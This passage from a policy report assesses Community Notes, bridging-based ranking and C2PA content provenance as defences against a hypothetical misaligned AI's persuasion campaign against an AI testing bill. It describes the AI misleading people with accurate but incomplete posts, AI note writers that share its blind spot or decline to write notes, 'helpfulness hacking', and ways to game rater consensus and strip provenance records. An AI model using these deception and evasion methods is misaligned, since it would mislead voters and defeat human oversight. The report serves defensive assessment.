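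Other evidence is more encouraging. Human writers commonly use notes to supply context. In the R Street data, they ticked "missing important context" on 59.5% of their notes and "factual error" on 58.1%. Raters can choose "important context" as a reason for finding a note helpful, and *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a dataset of notes and the reasons behind their ratings, defines that reason to include background that transforms the meaning of a claim. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also found that posts that drew the objection that no note was needed had about three times the odds of ending up with a displayed note, perhaps because argument attracts raters.

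Writers can tick several boxes at once, however, and the boxes record what they meant to do, not what raters accepted. A fairer test, which X's public data allow, would compare display rates for notes marked only "missing important context" with those marked only "factual error". Until someone publishes that comparison, it seems reasonable to expect notes that supply a narrow missing fact to be displayed nearly as often as corrections, and notes that make wider comparisons to be displayed much less often. Opinion on the testing bill may not yet divide along the lines that separate X's raters, which would help notes about it get displayed. That advantage would disappear if the campaign turned the bill into a partisan issue.

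### A note answers one post

Suppose the campaign's personas publish 2,000 posts about the burden of outside testing over eighteen months, each with a different true story. A note on the hospital story doesn't address the school that lost a tutoring program or the start-up that missed a funding round. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) contrasts notes, which usually rebut one post, with professional fact-checks, which can address a more general claim.

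At the 3.3% rate, 66 of the 2,000 posts would carry a note. If likes are a fair guide to attention, the 5.3% figure means that notes would remove only about a twentieth of the campaign's influence on X, even if each note wiped out its post's effect. The starting estimate of 0.4 to 0.6 points would fall by only 0.02 to 0.03 points. The op-eds, consultation comments and newsletter would get no notes because they are outside X.

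The other 1,934 posts might even gain a little credibility. Wack and Warren cite an experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines led people to rate the unlabeled ones as more accurate. A reader who knows that X marks misleading posts may assume that a post without a note has passed a check.

Copying an approved note onto similar posts would help, but Li and colleagues list this as an open research problem because people might lose trust in notes that software adds to posts they think don't need them. Copying is better suited to a false rumor that returns in slightly different words than to this campaign, whose stories differ in their facts and share only the conclusion they lead to.

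### When AI writes the notes

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025, through an interface open to outside developers. The software receives posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or less directly, for example by asking Grok whether the post is true. It proposes notes, and human contributors rate them as they rate any others.

A new writer has to pass checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A separate model must also predict that enough of them will seem helpful, partly by judging whether they address the post's claims without adding opinion. Once the writer passes, its daily allowance depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated Helpful minus the number rated Not Helpful, divided by all its recent notes. A 10% hit rate allows 50 notes a day and a 20% rate allows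 500.

AI's share of displayed notes grew quickly. Soon after the interface opened, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes displayed each day, according to a Tow Center analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. In June a single system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. It belongs to a team at X, whose company also makes Grok. Miller and colleagues, who built it, say AI writers have helped raise the number of notes reaching Helpful status each day by 86%.

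The best independent evidence on quality is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system published 1,614 notes on X, using Grok for research and GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note and to draft it. They compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters in the political center scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters also preferred the AI notes, by the smallest margin on the right.

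A smaller share of the AI notes were displayed (13.1%, against 18.0% of the human notes). The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually appeared after the human ones and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker included only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in display rates was too small to distinguish from chance.

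The AI's advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. Its typical mistake was correcting posts that didn't need it. Among posts with both kinds of note, 36.6% of unfavorable ratings of AI notes carried the "not needed" label, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The R Street analysis found the same weakness in AI writers when a post makes its point through irony, rhetoric or implied argument; the hospital post relies entirely on implication.

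The interface adds two difficulties. AI writers see only posts that someone has already questioned, and readers have little reason to question a well-made selection of true facts. The allowance also gives writers a reason to choose easy subjects. The operator of the midterms bot began writing health notes to improve the bot's numbers, and found that a note on the causes of body odor did well while notes on vaccine safety did badly.

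Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft some notes, which contributors then revise through ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes. The suggestions made notes more helpful, and Grok was most likely to adopt those that corrected a fact or added context. That is encouraging for the hospital case, where one contributor might know about the contract dispute. But X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

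### When the writer and the persuader share a blind spot

Models make correlated errors, mistakes they share because of common sources, training or influences. Suppose the misaligned AI behind the campaign is the model that drafts most of X's notes, or a closely related model. If its training taught it to overlook the problems that outside tests catch, it will leave them out of the engineer's posts and then miss the omission when it checks those posts. A model that pursued its goals more actively could notice the omission and decline to write a note.

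Human raters protect against part of this. They can reject a slanted note, and an openly partisan one is hard to pass because raters from different groups must agree on it. They protect less well against a slant that every group shares or that nobody notices. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used an automated check on health notes that raters had found helpful, and its verdict on correctness differed from the raters' in 14.0% of cases. The paper suggests that raters often reward fluent writing over rigor. Li and colleagues warned that AI trained to score well with raters might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes.

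Raters can do even less about a note that nobody proposes. People can still write their own, and in June 2026, 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal, but 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need for another. That is probably right in most cases, but it left those posts without a human-written alternative.

Using a second company's model provides only limited help. Wack and Warren used Perplexity's model to check a sample of Grok's verdicts. It agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones, which could reflect shared accuracy or shared error. The "mixed" verdicts are more relevant because accurate but misleading posts are likely to receive them. Perplexity's model rated 100 of the 167 "mixed" cases it could resolve as simply accurate. So the two models differ most on the kind of post the campaign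 would use, and a checker that looks only for false claims would approve most of the campaign's output.

AI writers' added coverage of ordinary falsehoods seems well worth the risk, since people still decide which notes appear. The gain is much smaller for the testing bill, because AI writers are weakest on implied claims. The risk is also larger, because one company's models now write most of the notes readers see. The sensible response is to keep the AI writers but limit the share of notes that comes from one family of models. Telling human writers which subjects the AI has been declining to write about would also help.

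### What an assessor should ask for

A platform that offers notes as a defense against such a campaign will probably quote the number of notes it displays or the drop in reposts. An assessor should ask for these figures as well:

- The share of views of misleading posts that came after a note appeared. The sample should include posts that independent reviewers judged accurate but misleading, whether or not anybody had flagged them.
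- Display rates for notes that tick only "missing important context" and for notes that tick only "factual error", with the share that the polarization filter stopped. A large gap between the rates would mean that the system mostly catches falsehoods.
- Coverage by theme. If notes appear on a few posts about outside testing while the rest of the theme goes unanswered, the total number of notes is no comfort.
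- The effect on the belief at stake. Researchers could randomly show people the hospital post with or without its note and ask both groups about the bill. If readers accept the note but their view of the bill doesn't change, the note has failed.
- The share of displayed notes by underlying model, and not just by account, since one operator can run several. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows AI's overall share.
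- The posts on which AI writers declined to propose a note, with their reasons.

The platform should also test its AI writers on known omissions. Reviewers could take 100 false posts and 100 accurate but misleading ones from old controversies whose full record is now public, have each model privately draft notes on them, and count how often the drafts name the false claim or the missing fact. With 100 posts of each kind, a gap of 20 percentage points between the two rates would be clear enough to act on. Repeating the test with misleading posts that each model wrote itself would show whether it misses its own omissions more often than other people's.

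## Testing whether ranking by cross-group agreement can be exploited

Notes help only if the platform displays the right ones, and X uses a formula to select them. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) published the formula when Community Notes was still a Twitter pilot of the same name, and X and Meta both still build their systems around it. It is the best-documented case of bridging-based ranking. For the testing bill, the main question is whether a misaligned AI could get rival camps to approve a note that misleads readers.

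### What each term does

The formula predicts the rating that a particular person will give a particular note, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept adjusts for a person who is unusually generous or harsh. The two factors represent viewpoint. Software places every rater on a single line according to past ratings, and places every note on the same line. The product of their factors is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative if they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. No one defines the line in advance, but on X it closely follows the political left and right.

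The note intercept, which serves as the note's score, is the approval that the model's other terms don't account for. A note appears under the post if its score passes about 0.40. In the 2022 version, notes scoring −0.08 or below were labeled Not Helpful, and notes with scores in between needed more ratings.

The software looks for values that bring its predictions close to the real ratings, but it also penalizes large values. In 2022 the penalty on intercepts (0.15) was five times the penalty on factors (0.03). Suppose the mean is 0.5 and only one camp has rated a note, with everyone giving it 1. The software can attribute the extra 0.5 to the note's general quality (its intercept) or to its appeal to that camp (its factor). If the camp's raters have a factor of 1, the exact fit with the smallest penalty gives about 0.08 to the note intercept and 0.42 to the note factor. The note therefore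 stays far below the threshold until people from the other camp approve of it too.

The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker explain that the penalty's size is fixed, while the evidence in favor of a well-liked note grows with more ratings.

### Four notes on the testing bill

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose there is no penalty, the mean is 0.5, the raters form two equal camps with factors of +1 and −1, and nobody is unusually generous. A note's score is then the midpoint of the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.5.

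| Note | Camp A's rating | Camp B's rating | Score | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the motives of the bill's sponsors | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Corrects the date of a committee vote | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Accurate but misleading | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Accurate and complete, but unwelcome to camp B | 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | No |

The third note might appear under a supporter's post about a serious fault that outside testers found in a hospital's diagnostic tool. It reads, "The developer fixed this fault before release. The hospital has reported no harm to patients." Both sentences are true, and people in both camps find them calm and useful. The note leaves out that the developer learned of the fault only from the outside test. Readers conclude that the developer had the problem under control, which is the impression the campaign is meant to create.

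The fourth note gives the missing figures on how often outside tests find faults that developers' own tests overlooked. Camp B's raters don't dispute the figures, but some consider the note an argument for the bill and mark it down, so it fails while the misleading note passes. Restoring the penalty would lower both scores somewhat, and the misleading note would need many ratings to stay above 0.40.

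Extra favorable ratings from one camp don't help a one-sided note. If nine people from camp A rate a note 1 and one person from camp B rates it 0, 90% of its ratings are favorable. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84%, would have passed it, but the bridging formula gives it a score of 0.

Accuracy affects a score only when raters notice and reward it, because none of the terms represents truth. Wojcik and colleagues warned at the start that large groups might rate a misleading note helpful because it fits what they already believe.

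A second feature of the 2022 design could make the problem worse. After a first round of scoring, the software dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, then scored everything again. Together with a similar filter on people who had written poor notes, this removed about half of all raters. The agreement filter kept out careless and hostile raters, but an expert who correctly rejected four popular, misleading notes out of ten would have matched only 60% of the verdicts, and the second round would have ignored her ratings.

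The single line of disagreement matters more for this bill, because the left and the right may each contain both supporters and opponents of outside testing. If the people who rate the hospital note are mostly readers of the retired engineer's newsletter, some on the left and some on the right, the formula would treat their approval as agreement between rivals, although they all think the same about the bill. Adding a second line of disagreement barely improved the 2022 predictions (the typical error fell from 0.076 to 0.073), and Selvam and colleagues point out that extra lines might capture differences in tone or humor instead of politics. One line is therefore a sensible choice for notes in general, but it misses the disagreement on any new issue that divides people differently.

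### Agreement that coordinated raters fake

A campaign could get a high score either by controlling some of the raters or by writing notes that real people on both sides like.

Selvam and colleagues tested the first possibility in July 2026, using X's published data up to January 2025. They found that coordinated raters could get up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores past the threshold using fewer than ten ratings. The share rose to 31.6% when they counted every note below the threshold, including those that had nearly passed. None of the notes that raters had clearly judged unhelpful could pass with so few added ratings.

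These figures apply to the core formula alone, without X's other safeguards. The researchers used a simulation, so nobody else reacted to the manipulated notes. On the live site, a displayed note attracts more ratings, and a bad one can lose its status. Some of the researchers' simplifications may instead understate the risk, since a more exact calculation might find that even fewer ratings were enough. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes for X's parent company, which gave them unusual access and an interest in showing that the problem is under control.

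X already looked for accounts that rate suspiciously alike and rescored notes without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also required at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the line. In response to the study, it added a second score, calculated only from the ratings of contributors X had invited to rate that particular note. If the two scores differ too much, the note doesn't appear. This remedy is well aimed because coordinated raters need to choose which note they rate, and invited raters don't make that choice. The researchers estimate that sampling 1% of raters would force an attacker to hold a hundred times as many accounts.

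The remaining exposure is unclear, so an assessor should ask X to repeat the 10.7% calculation with every safeguard switched on. Patience helps a campaign less here than elsewhere, because accounts that repeatedly rate together leave a pattern that becomes more visible with each note. Investigators are responsible for finding such accounts.

The safeguards are less suited to stopping real people who rate notes on request. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. The note reached Helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status. Notes sometimes lose Helpful status for ordinary reasons, so the appeal may not have been the cause,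 but the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

In the Kennedy case the aim was to remove a note, which is easier than getting one displayed. A note needs approval from both camps, so a drop in one camp's approval is enough to remove it, as the fourth note in the table shows. A defender of the testing bill should therefore check which notes disappeared as well as which ones appeared.

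### Agreement that good writing earns

Sampling and account checks don't stop a note that people on both sides sincerely approve of. Several research groups have been building AI systems to write such text, for good reasons.

The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People with different opinions on a question each write down their view. One language model drafts statements for the whole group, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members criticize the winning draft, and the system revises it. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiment took place in April and May 2023 with a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators.

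The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, and that the statements took account of dissenters rather than simply siding with the majority. The models were also from 2023 and are weak by current standards.

The second model matters most to a defender. It estimates approval from opposed people before any of them has read the text, so the system can discard drafts that would fail. This is harmless when the drafts fairly summarize what the group thinks, but it offers no protection when they don't, because the model predicts endorsement, not accuracy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants, on the assumption that they are already informed. That assumption is usually wrong for people rating a note about an obscure contract dispute.

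The experiment shows less about belief than the word "consensus" suggests. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes "common ground" as claims people accept for the sake of the conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. Someone could therefore endorse a group statement on testing without changing their vote. Similarly, raters may approve a misleading note that doesn't change their opinion of the bill. The note mainly endangers the readers who see it afterward, because they take its display as a sign that both sides checked it.

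Li and colleagues, who include members of X's team, also propose training AI note writers on the community's ratings. A model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft, combine the predictions into an expected note intercept and use that as the reward. They compare the predictive part to Supernotes, a system that combines several proposed notes on a post into one new note. This training would make the writer better at producing whatever raters reward, whether or not it is accurate. Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking".

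The reasons that raters ticked for their verdicts suggest what earned Li and Bakker's AI notes their higher ratings.

| Reason ticked | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources (favorable ratings) | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language (favorable ratings) | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased (unfavorable ratings) | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect (unfavorable ratings) | 24.0% | 22.6% |
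| Missing key points (unfavorable ratings) | 38.4% | 39.0% |

The AI notes did better on tone and sourcing. Among people who disliked a note, complaints about errors and omissions were about equally common for both kinds of note. The AI notes may still have been more accurate overall, because they drew proportionally fewer unfavorable ratings and their sources were somewhat better, averaging 3.48 against 3.21 on an outside scale of factual reporting that runs from 0 to 5. But raters can see tone and links at a glance, while they can notice an omission only if they already know the missing fact. A writer that improved only the visible qualities would therefore still gain approval.

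AI writers' advantage seems to hold on divisive subjects. In the R Street Institute's data, 15.8% of AI notes on politics reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones. Across all subjects, the rates were 18.0% and 8.9%. Part of the difference arises because AI writers can only submit notes that call a post misleading, while 17.6% of human notes said the post was fine. Even if none of those human notes reached Helpful status, excluding them would raise the overall human rate only to about 10.8%. AI writers also cover different posts, so the comparison overstates the effect of writing skill alone.

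Labeling notes as AI-written may not offer much protection either. On X, raters could see which notes came from AI and still preferred Li and Bakker's AI-written notes. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI, but that study asked only about the idea and didn't show participants any AI output.

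These studies show that current models are good at finding words that opposed groups accept, but no writer in them was trying to mislead anyone. A fairly cheap experiment could test whether the groups would still approve of a note that left out a decisive fact. Researchers could take old controversies whose full record is now public and have one model write two equally polished notes on each, one complete and one without the decisive fact. A politically balanced panel would rate the notes in private and learn the full story afterward. If the incomplete notes scored as well as the complete ones, bridging would offer little defense against a campaign that misleads with true statements.

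### Bridging in feeds

Community Notes uses bridging to select corrections, but a feed would use it to select posts, including the campaign's. Supporters want platforms to reward posts that diverse audiences respond to positively, even on divisive topics, because ranking by total engagement tends to favor whatever excites one side.

The early applications that Wojcik and colleagues describe are small. Researchers published a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts both Democrats and Republicans had liked. Polis, a tool for public consultations, groups participants by their votes and promotes statements that every group supports. Neither is an experiment on how a bridging feed affects people's beliefs. A feed would probably also have to rely on likes and replies, which are a poorer guide to accuracy than a form that lets raters select "Incorrect".

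Suppose a feed ranks posts by approval in whichever camp likes them less. A supporter's detailed report on faults that testers caught gets 95% approval from one camp and 40% from the other. The retired engineer's mild post about the hospital delay gets 60% from both. The report would lead 67.5% to 60% if the feed ranked by average approval, but under this rule the engineer's post leads 60% to 40%. The rule exists to rank vicious posts low, and it would also do that to one that got 90% and 5%.

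Reach was the most uncertain input in the estimate of the campaign's force, so a feed that favored the campaign's posts could matter more than a few misleading notes. If such a feed doubled the reach of the campaign's written messages from 10% to 20% of voters, the lasting shift would rise from 0.2–0.4 points to 0.5–0.7 points. The doubling is an assumption, and supporters of the bill could write bridging posts too. They would be at a disadvantage only if their best evidence is harder for the other side to accept.

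### How tightly bridging confines a persuader

The limits on a persuader are stricter than the example of the hospital note suggests. With a mean of 0.5, a note has to average 0.90 to pass. If slightly more than 5% of the raters in each camp knew that the outside test had found the fault and gave the note 0, its average would fall from 0.95 to below 0.90 and it would not appear. A small informed minority can therefore stop a misleading note that everybody else likes, without having to suspect an AI or identify the author.

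The limits also rule out much ordinary propaganda. The campaign can't insult either side or rely on claims that only one of them believes. It may have to concede that outside testers catch real faults, because most people would reject a message that denied it, and repeating that concession would partly make its opponents' case.

Wojcik and colleagues offer evidence that the formula picks useful notes. In a survey of 15,935 Twitter users in April 2022, people who saw a selected note were 26% less likely to agree with the main claim of the post. In an earlier wave with 7,387 users, notes chosen by the bridging approach reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes that passed the old 84% rule. Democrats found the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about 10 points more.

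But the researchers counted a note as informative if it moved readers away from a post that a contributor had called misleading, so a clever note that led readers to reject a true claim would also have counted. Expert review is stronger evidence because it checks the notes themselves. In CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, reviewers who included a virologist and an infectious-disease doctor examined a random sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines and found that most were accurate and cited credible sources. However, there is a large public record on vaccines, and the contributors who wrote those notes were mostly trying to be accurate.

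Informed raters can't protect the ranking when there are too few of them. If the contract is confidential and the test report unpublished, perhaps one rater in a thousand knows what the note left out. A patient campaign can wait for stories where few people know the omitted facts, while a hurried one has to use whatever is in the news. The formula also scores notes one at a time. Twenty notes could each give a fair account of one harmless alarm and together suggest that outside testing never finds anything.

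A slower shift in beliefs that both camps share is harder to correct. The factors capture differences between raters, so the effect of a shared belief on ratings ends up in the note intercept, where it looks like quality. If the campaign spent eighteen months making left and right equally relaxed about AI, notes that took the relaxed view for granted would score higher. No one could tell from the ratings alone whether the notes had improved or the raters' beliefs had changed.

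Bridging therefore looks like a good defense against lies and partisan manipulation but a weak one against this campaign. It is weakest early, while few people know the facts and the bill isn't yet a partisan issue. Later, when committed supporters of testing have learned the record and rate notes regularly, the 5% veto could start to work.

### Telling approval from accuracy

No one can tell from the score alone whether it has stopped tracking accuracy, so accuracy has to be checked using information from outside the ratings. Poynter's Alex Mahadevan made a similar recommendation, urging X to involve fact-checkers and balance its consensus model with better tracking of notes' accuracy (Poynter, 2025).

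Expert review is the most direct method. Every few months, reviewers would take a random sample of displayed notes on a subject and judge, without seeing the scores, whether each note's statements are true and whether the public record contains a fact that would change what a reader concludes. The second question is needed to catch notes that are accurate but misleading, and a platform that asked only the first would be falsely reassured. For a contested bill, the reviewers should include both supporters and opponents of that bill, not just people from the left and right. About 140 notes from each period would be enough to detect a rise in the misleading share from 5% to 15%. If the share rose that much while helpfulness scores held steady, or if notes with very high scores were no more accurate than notes that barely passed, that would show that the scores were no longer a reliable guide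 to accuracy.

Delayed re-rating would have new raters judge an old note six months later, alongside the record, once the test report is public. If the hospital note's average fell from 0.95 to 0.60 in both camps, its score would drop from 0.45 to 0.10 and it would no longer qualify. X would have locked the note's status long before then, so the re-rating would have to run as a separate audit. Because raters' standards may change over time, the audit also needs a comparison group of notes on subjects where nothing new emerged. A larger drop for notes about outside testing than for the comparison notes would be the warning sign.

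A platform that can't wait six months could give a random half of its solicited raters a short background file before they vote. If informed raters approve of a note much less than the others do, the note's approval depends on what people don't know. Whoever writes the file has a lot of influence, so the platform should publish it and let both sides of the dispute add to it. Li and colleagues suggest a version in which one AI attacks the note and another defends it while the rater judges. This could quickly reveal a missing fact, provided the two AIs don't share the note writer's blind spots.

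## Checking what a content provenance record proves

A provenance record shows where a file came from, which software can check in a moment, while notes and bridging both depend on people's judgment of what a message says. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Content Credentials can settle some disputes over faked media, but the campaign on the testing bill mostly publishes text that it has no need to fake.

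### From the file to the reader's check

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture outside the hospital with a camera that supports the standard. The process that C2PA describes goes roughly like this:

1. The camera calculates a hash of the image, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
2. It writes a list of statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions, and includes the hash. The others might give the time, the camera model, any edits and any use of AI.
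3. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but producing it takes the private one.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms which product or organization the key belongs to.
5. The reader's software consults a trust list to see whether it should accept that certificate. C2PA froze its interim list on January 1, 2026, and replaced it with an official one. To get a signing certificate under the new system, a product has to pass the group's conformance program.
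6. The software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature. It should also check that nobody has revoked the certificate.

According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a trusted time stamp lets software confirm years later that the certificate was valid at signing. If an editor crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches. A later editor can vouch for the cropped version by signing it.

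A successful check shows that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it and that the signer holds an accepted certificate. C2PA says the check can't show whether the content is true. The record doesn't have to name a person, although an optional extension allows it.

### A forged video and a signed article

Provenance records are most useful against forgery. Suppose a video appears to show the minister behind the testing bill announcing that she is dropping it. Her ministry has signed all its videos for a year, and this one has no signature. If the forger had altered a genuine ministry video, the hash wouldn't match, and if the forger had signed the fake with another key, the certificate wouldn't name the ministry. A journalist can see within a minute that the video didn't come through the ministry's usual channel, and can phone the ministry to ask about it.

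The missing signature is informative only because the ministry always signs. If the video were presented as a guest's phone recording from a private dinner, nobody would expect a signature, so its absence would prove nothing. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without a record.

Now suppose a real researcher publishes an article on the hospital story. An AI assistant drafted it, and she checked every fact and signed the PDF under her own name. The hash matches, the signature is valid, the certificate is on the list, and the identity extension confirms who she is. But the article still leaves out the faults that the testers caught. The record doesn't show why the assistant suggested the subject, who paid for her time, which evidence she never saw, or whether forty other people received similar drafts.

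An openly labeled AI account could pass the same check. Its record would correctly list an AI model as the article's author. Readers would know more than the retired engineer's readers do, but they still wouldn't know that the model's goals depend on defeating the bill. C2PA designed its standard to establish only authentic origin, so a record can't show whether the intent behind an article is honest.

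### Records, watermarks and detectors in plain text

A provenance record is data attached to a piece of content. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, so it can survive when someone strips the attached data, and it can help software find a stored copy of the record. A detector needs neither a record nor a watermark, since it guesses from style whether AI produced the content. Tools that read provenance records only extract what the creator or publisher put there. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that these tools don't check whether AI made the content, though people often confuse them with detectors.

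All three work less well with plain text than with pictures. A PDF or web page can carry a record, but a comment pasted into a consultation form has no file to hold one. C2PA therefore encodes the record in invisible characters between the visible ones. *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains that the scheme uses 256 characters that normally select variant forms of a letter or symbol, and that this breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard for digital text. The characters are meant to survive copying and pasting, but they are lost if someone retypes the comment or if the consultation form removes unusual characters.

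A text watermark slightly shifts a model's choice of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. Suppose a secret rule favors half of all tokens, and the watermark makes the model pick favored ones 60% of the time. A 50-token post would then contain about 30 favored tokens, and ordinary text has at least that many about one time in ten. A 200-token passage would contain about 120, which ordinary text reaches about one time in 350. But if an editor reworded half of that passage, the count would drop to about 110, which ordinary text reaches about one time in eleven. Real schemes are more sophisticated, but they also need long passages, and editing weakens them too.

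The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content reflects these limits. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies that sign the code must watermark free-form text above 200 tokens, even though the result is less reliable. They don't have to watermark shorter text, and they may restrict the detection tool to verified experts such as researchers and fact-checkers. The engineer's post about the hospital is 32 words long, so the code wouldn't require a watermark on it.

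Detectors are limited in a different way, because they flag AI-drafted text whether or not it belongs to a campaign. Suppose AI drafted 200 of 1,000 comments on the bill, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 220 comments, 40 of them written by people. Many of the other 180 would come from citizens who wanted help with their wording, so the clerk could not identify a campaign from the flags alone, even with a perfect detector.

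### Who uses records, and how they fail

Camera makers and AI developers have adopted the standard unevenly. In May, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organizations, starting with two camera models in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sony has extended its records to video, according to Digital Camera World's *Social feeds are being flooded by AI fakes*. OpenAI attached records to videos from its Sora app. Indicator found that Meta apparently wasn't adding records to images and videos from its own AI site, even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

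Platforms are the least reliable step in getting provenance information to viewers. The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight of them in 2025. According to *Platform Transparency Falters*, a secondhand account of the test, only YouTube disclosed that AI had made the video, and it did so where few viewers would look. In a larger audit, Indicator published 516 posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. Some labels do reach users. TikTok says it has labeled more than 3 billion videos, though that total includes videos that creators disclosed themselves and videos identified by other detection methods.

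A file can also lose its record before it reaches a platform. The Decoder found that a Sora video kept its record when saved with the download button but lost it when saved by right-clicking. Sora also put a visible logo on its clips, but Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reported that within a week of the app's release, people had posted tutorials for removing it.

These losses weaken the check on the minister's video. If the ministry signs 99% of its videos, a missing signature is about 100 times as likely on a forgery as on a genuine ministry video. If the platform then strips nine out of ten records, about 90% of the genuine videos also reach viewers without a signature, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery. An assessor should therefore upload signed files to each relevant platform and count how many records remain visible to an ordinary user.

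Content can also carry a false record. In 2025 a photographer who goes by Horshack showed that Nikon's Z6 III could sign images it shouldn't have. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later demonstration in which the camera signed an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

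Revoking the certificates didn't end the problem. Cameras that already held one could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. Online validators also kept accepting the pictures because, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains, they didn't check for revocation by default. The Nikon case shows that a record can be false even when the cryptography works, because the camera signed pictures it shouldn't have. That is easier than breaking modern cryptography, which C2PA says faking a record would require. Before relying on a validator, an assessor should give it a file signed with a revoked certificate and check whether it reports the revocation.

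### What labels do to belief

Even a label that reaches every reader may not change what they think. The most direct test is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The labels had no significant effect on that shift, on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they would share it.

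Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so inattention doesn't explain the result. With roughly 530 people per group, the experiment could have missed a reduction of a point or two, but it is unlikely to have missed one that removed most of the effect. The result is consistent with the election studies, in which participants knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds.

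Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. People may rate an argument as weak and still be swayed by it, so these findings may not conflict with the 2025 experiment.

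None of this quite matches the testing bill, because an AI has an obvious stake in whether regulators can halt an AI deployment but not in whether colleges pay athletes. The label "An AI wrote this" might therefore make readers more cautious about the bill than about college sports. A label that explained the conflict of interest might make them even more cautious, but that is an untested guess.

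The opposite worry is that a verified origin could make misleading content more convincing. The 2025 experiment offers mildly reassuring, though only indirect, evidence, because naming a human policy expert as the author didn't make the message more persuasive than naming nobody. A badge may add little to one message from a stranger, but it could matter more for the retired engineer, whose readers already trust him and would take the badge as proof that the words are his.

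Researchers could test this directly by showing people the hospital article with no badge, with a badge reading "verified origin", or with one that adds "this does not confirm accuracy or completeness". They would then ask people whether the article gave the full story and what they thought of the bill. If the "verified origin" badge alone made more people believe they had read the full story, platforms should change the wording before displaying it widely.

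### What the law required in October 2026

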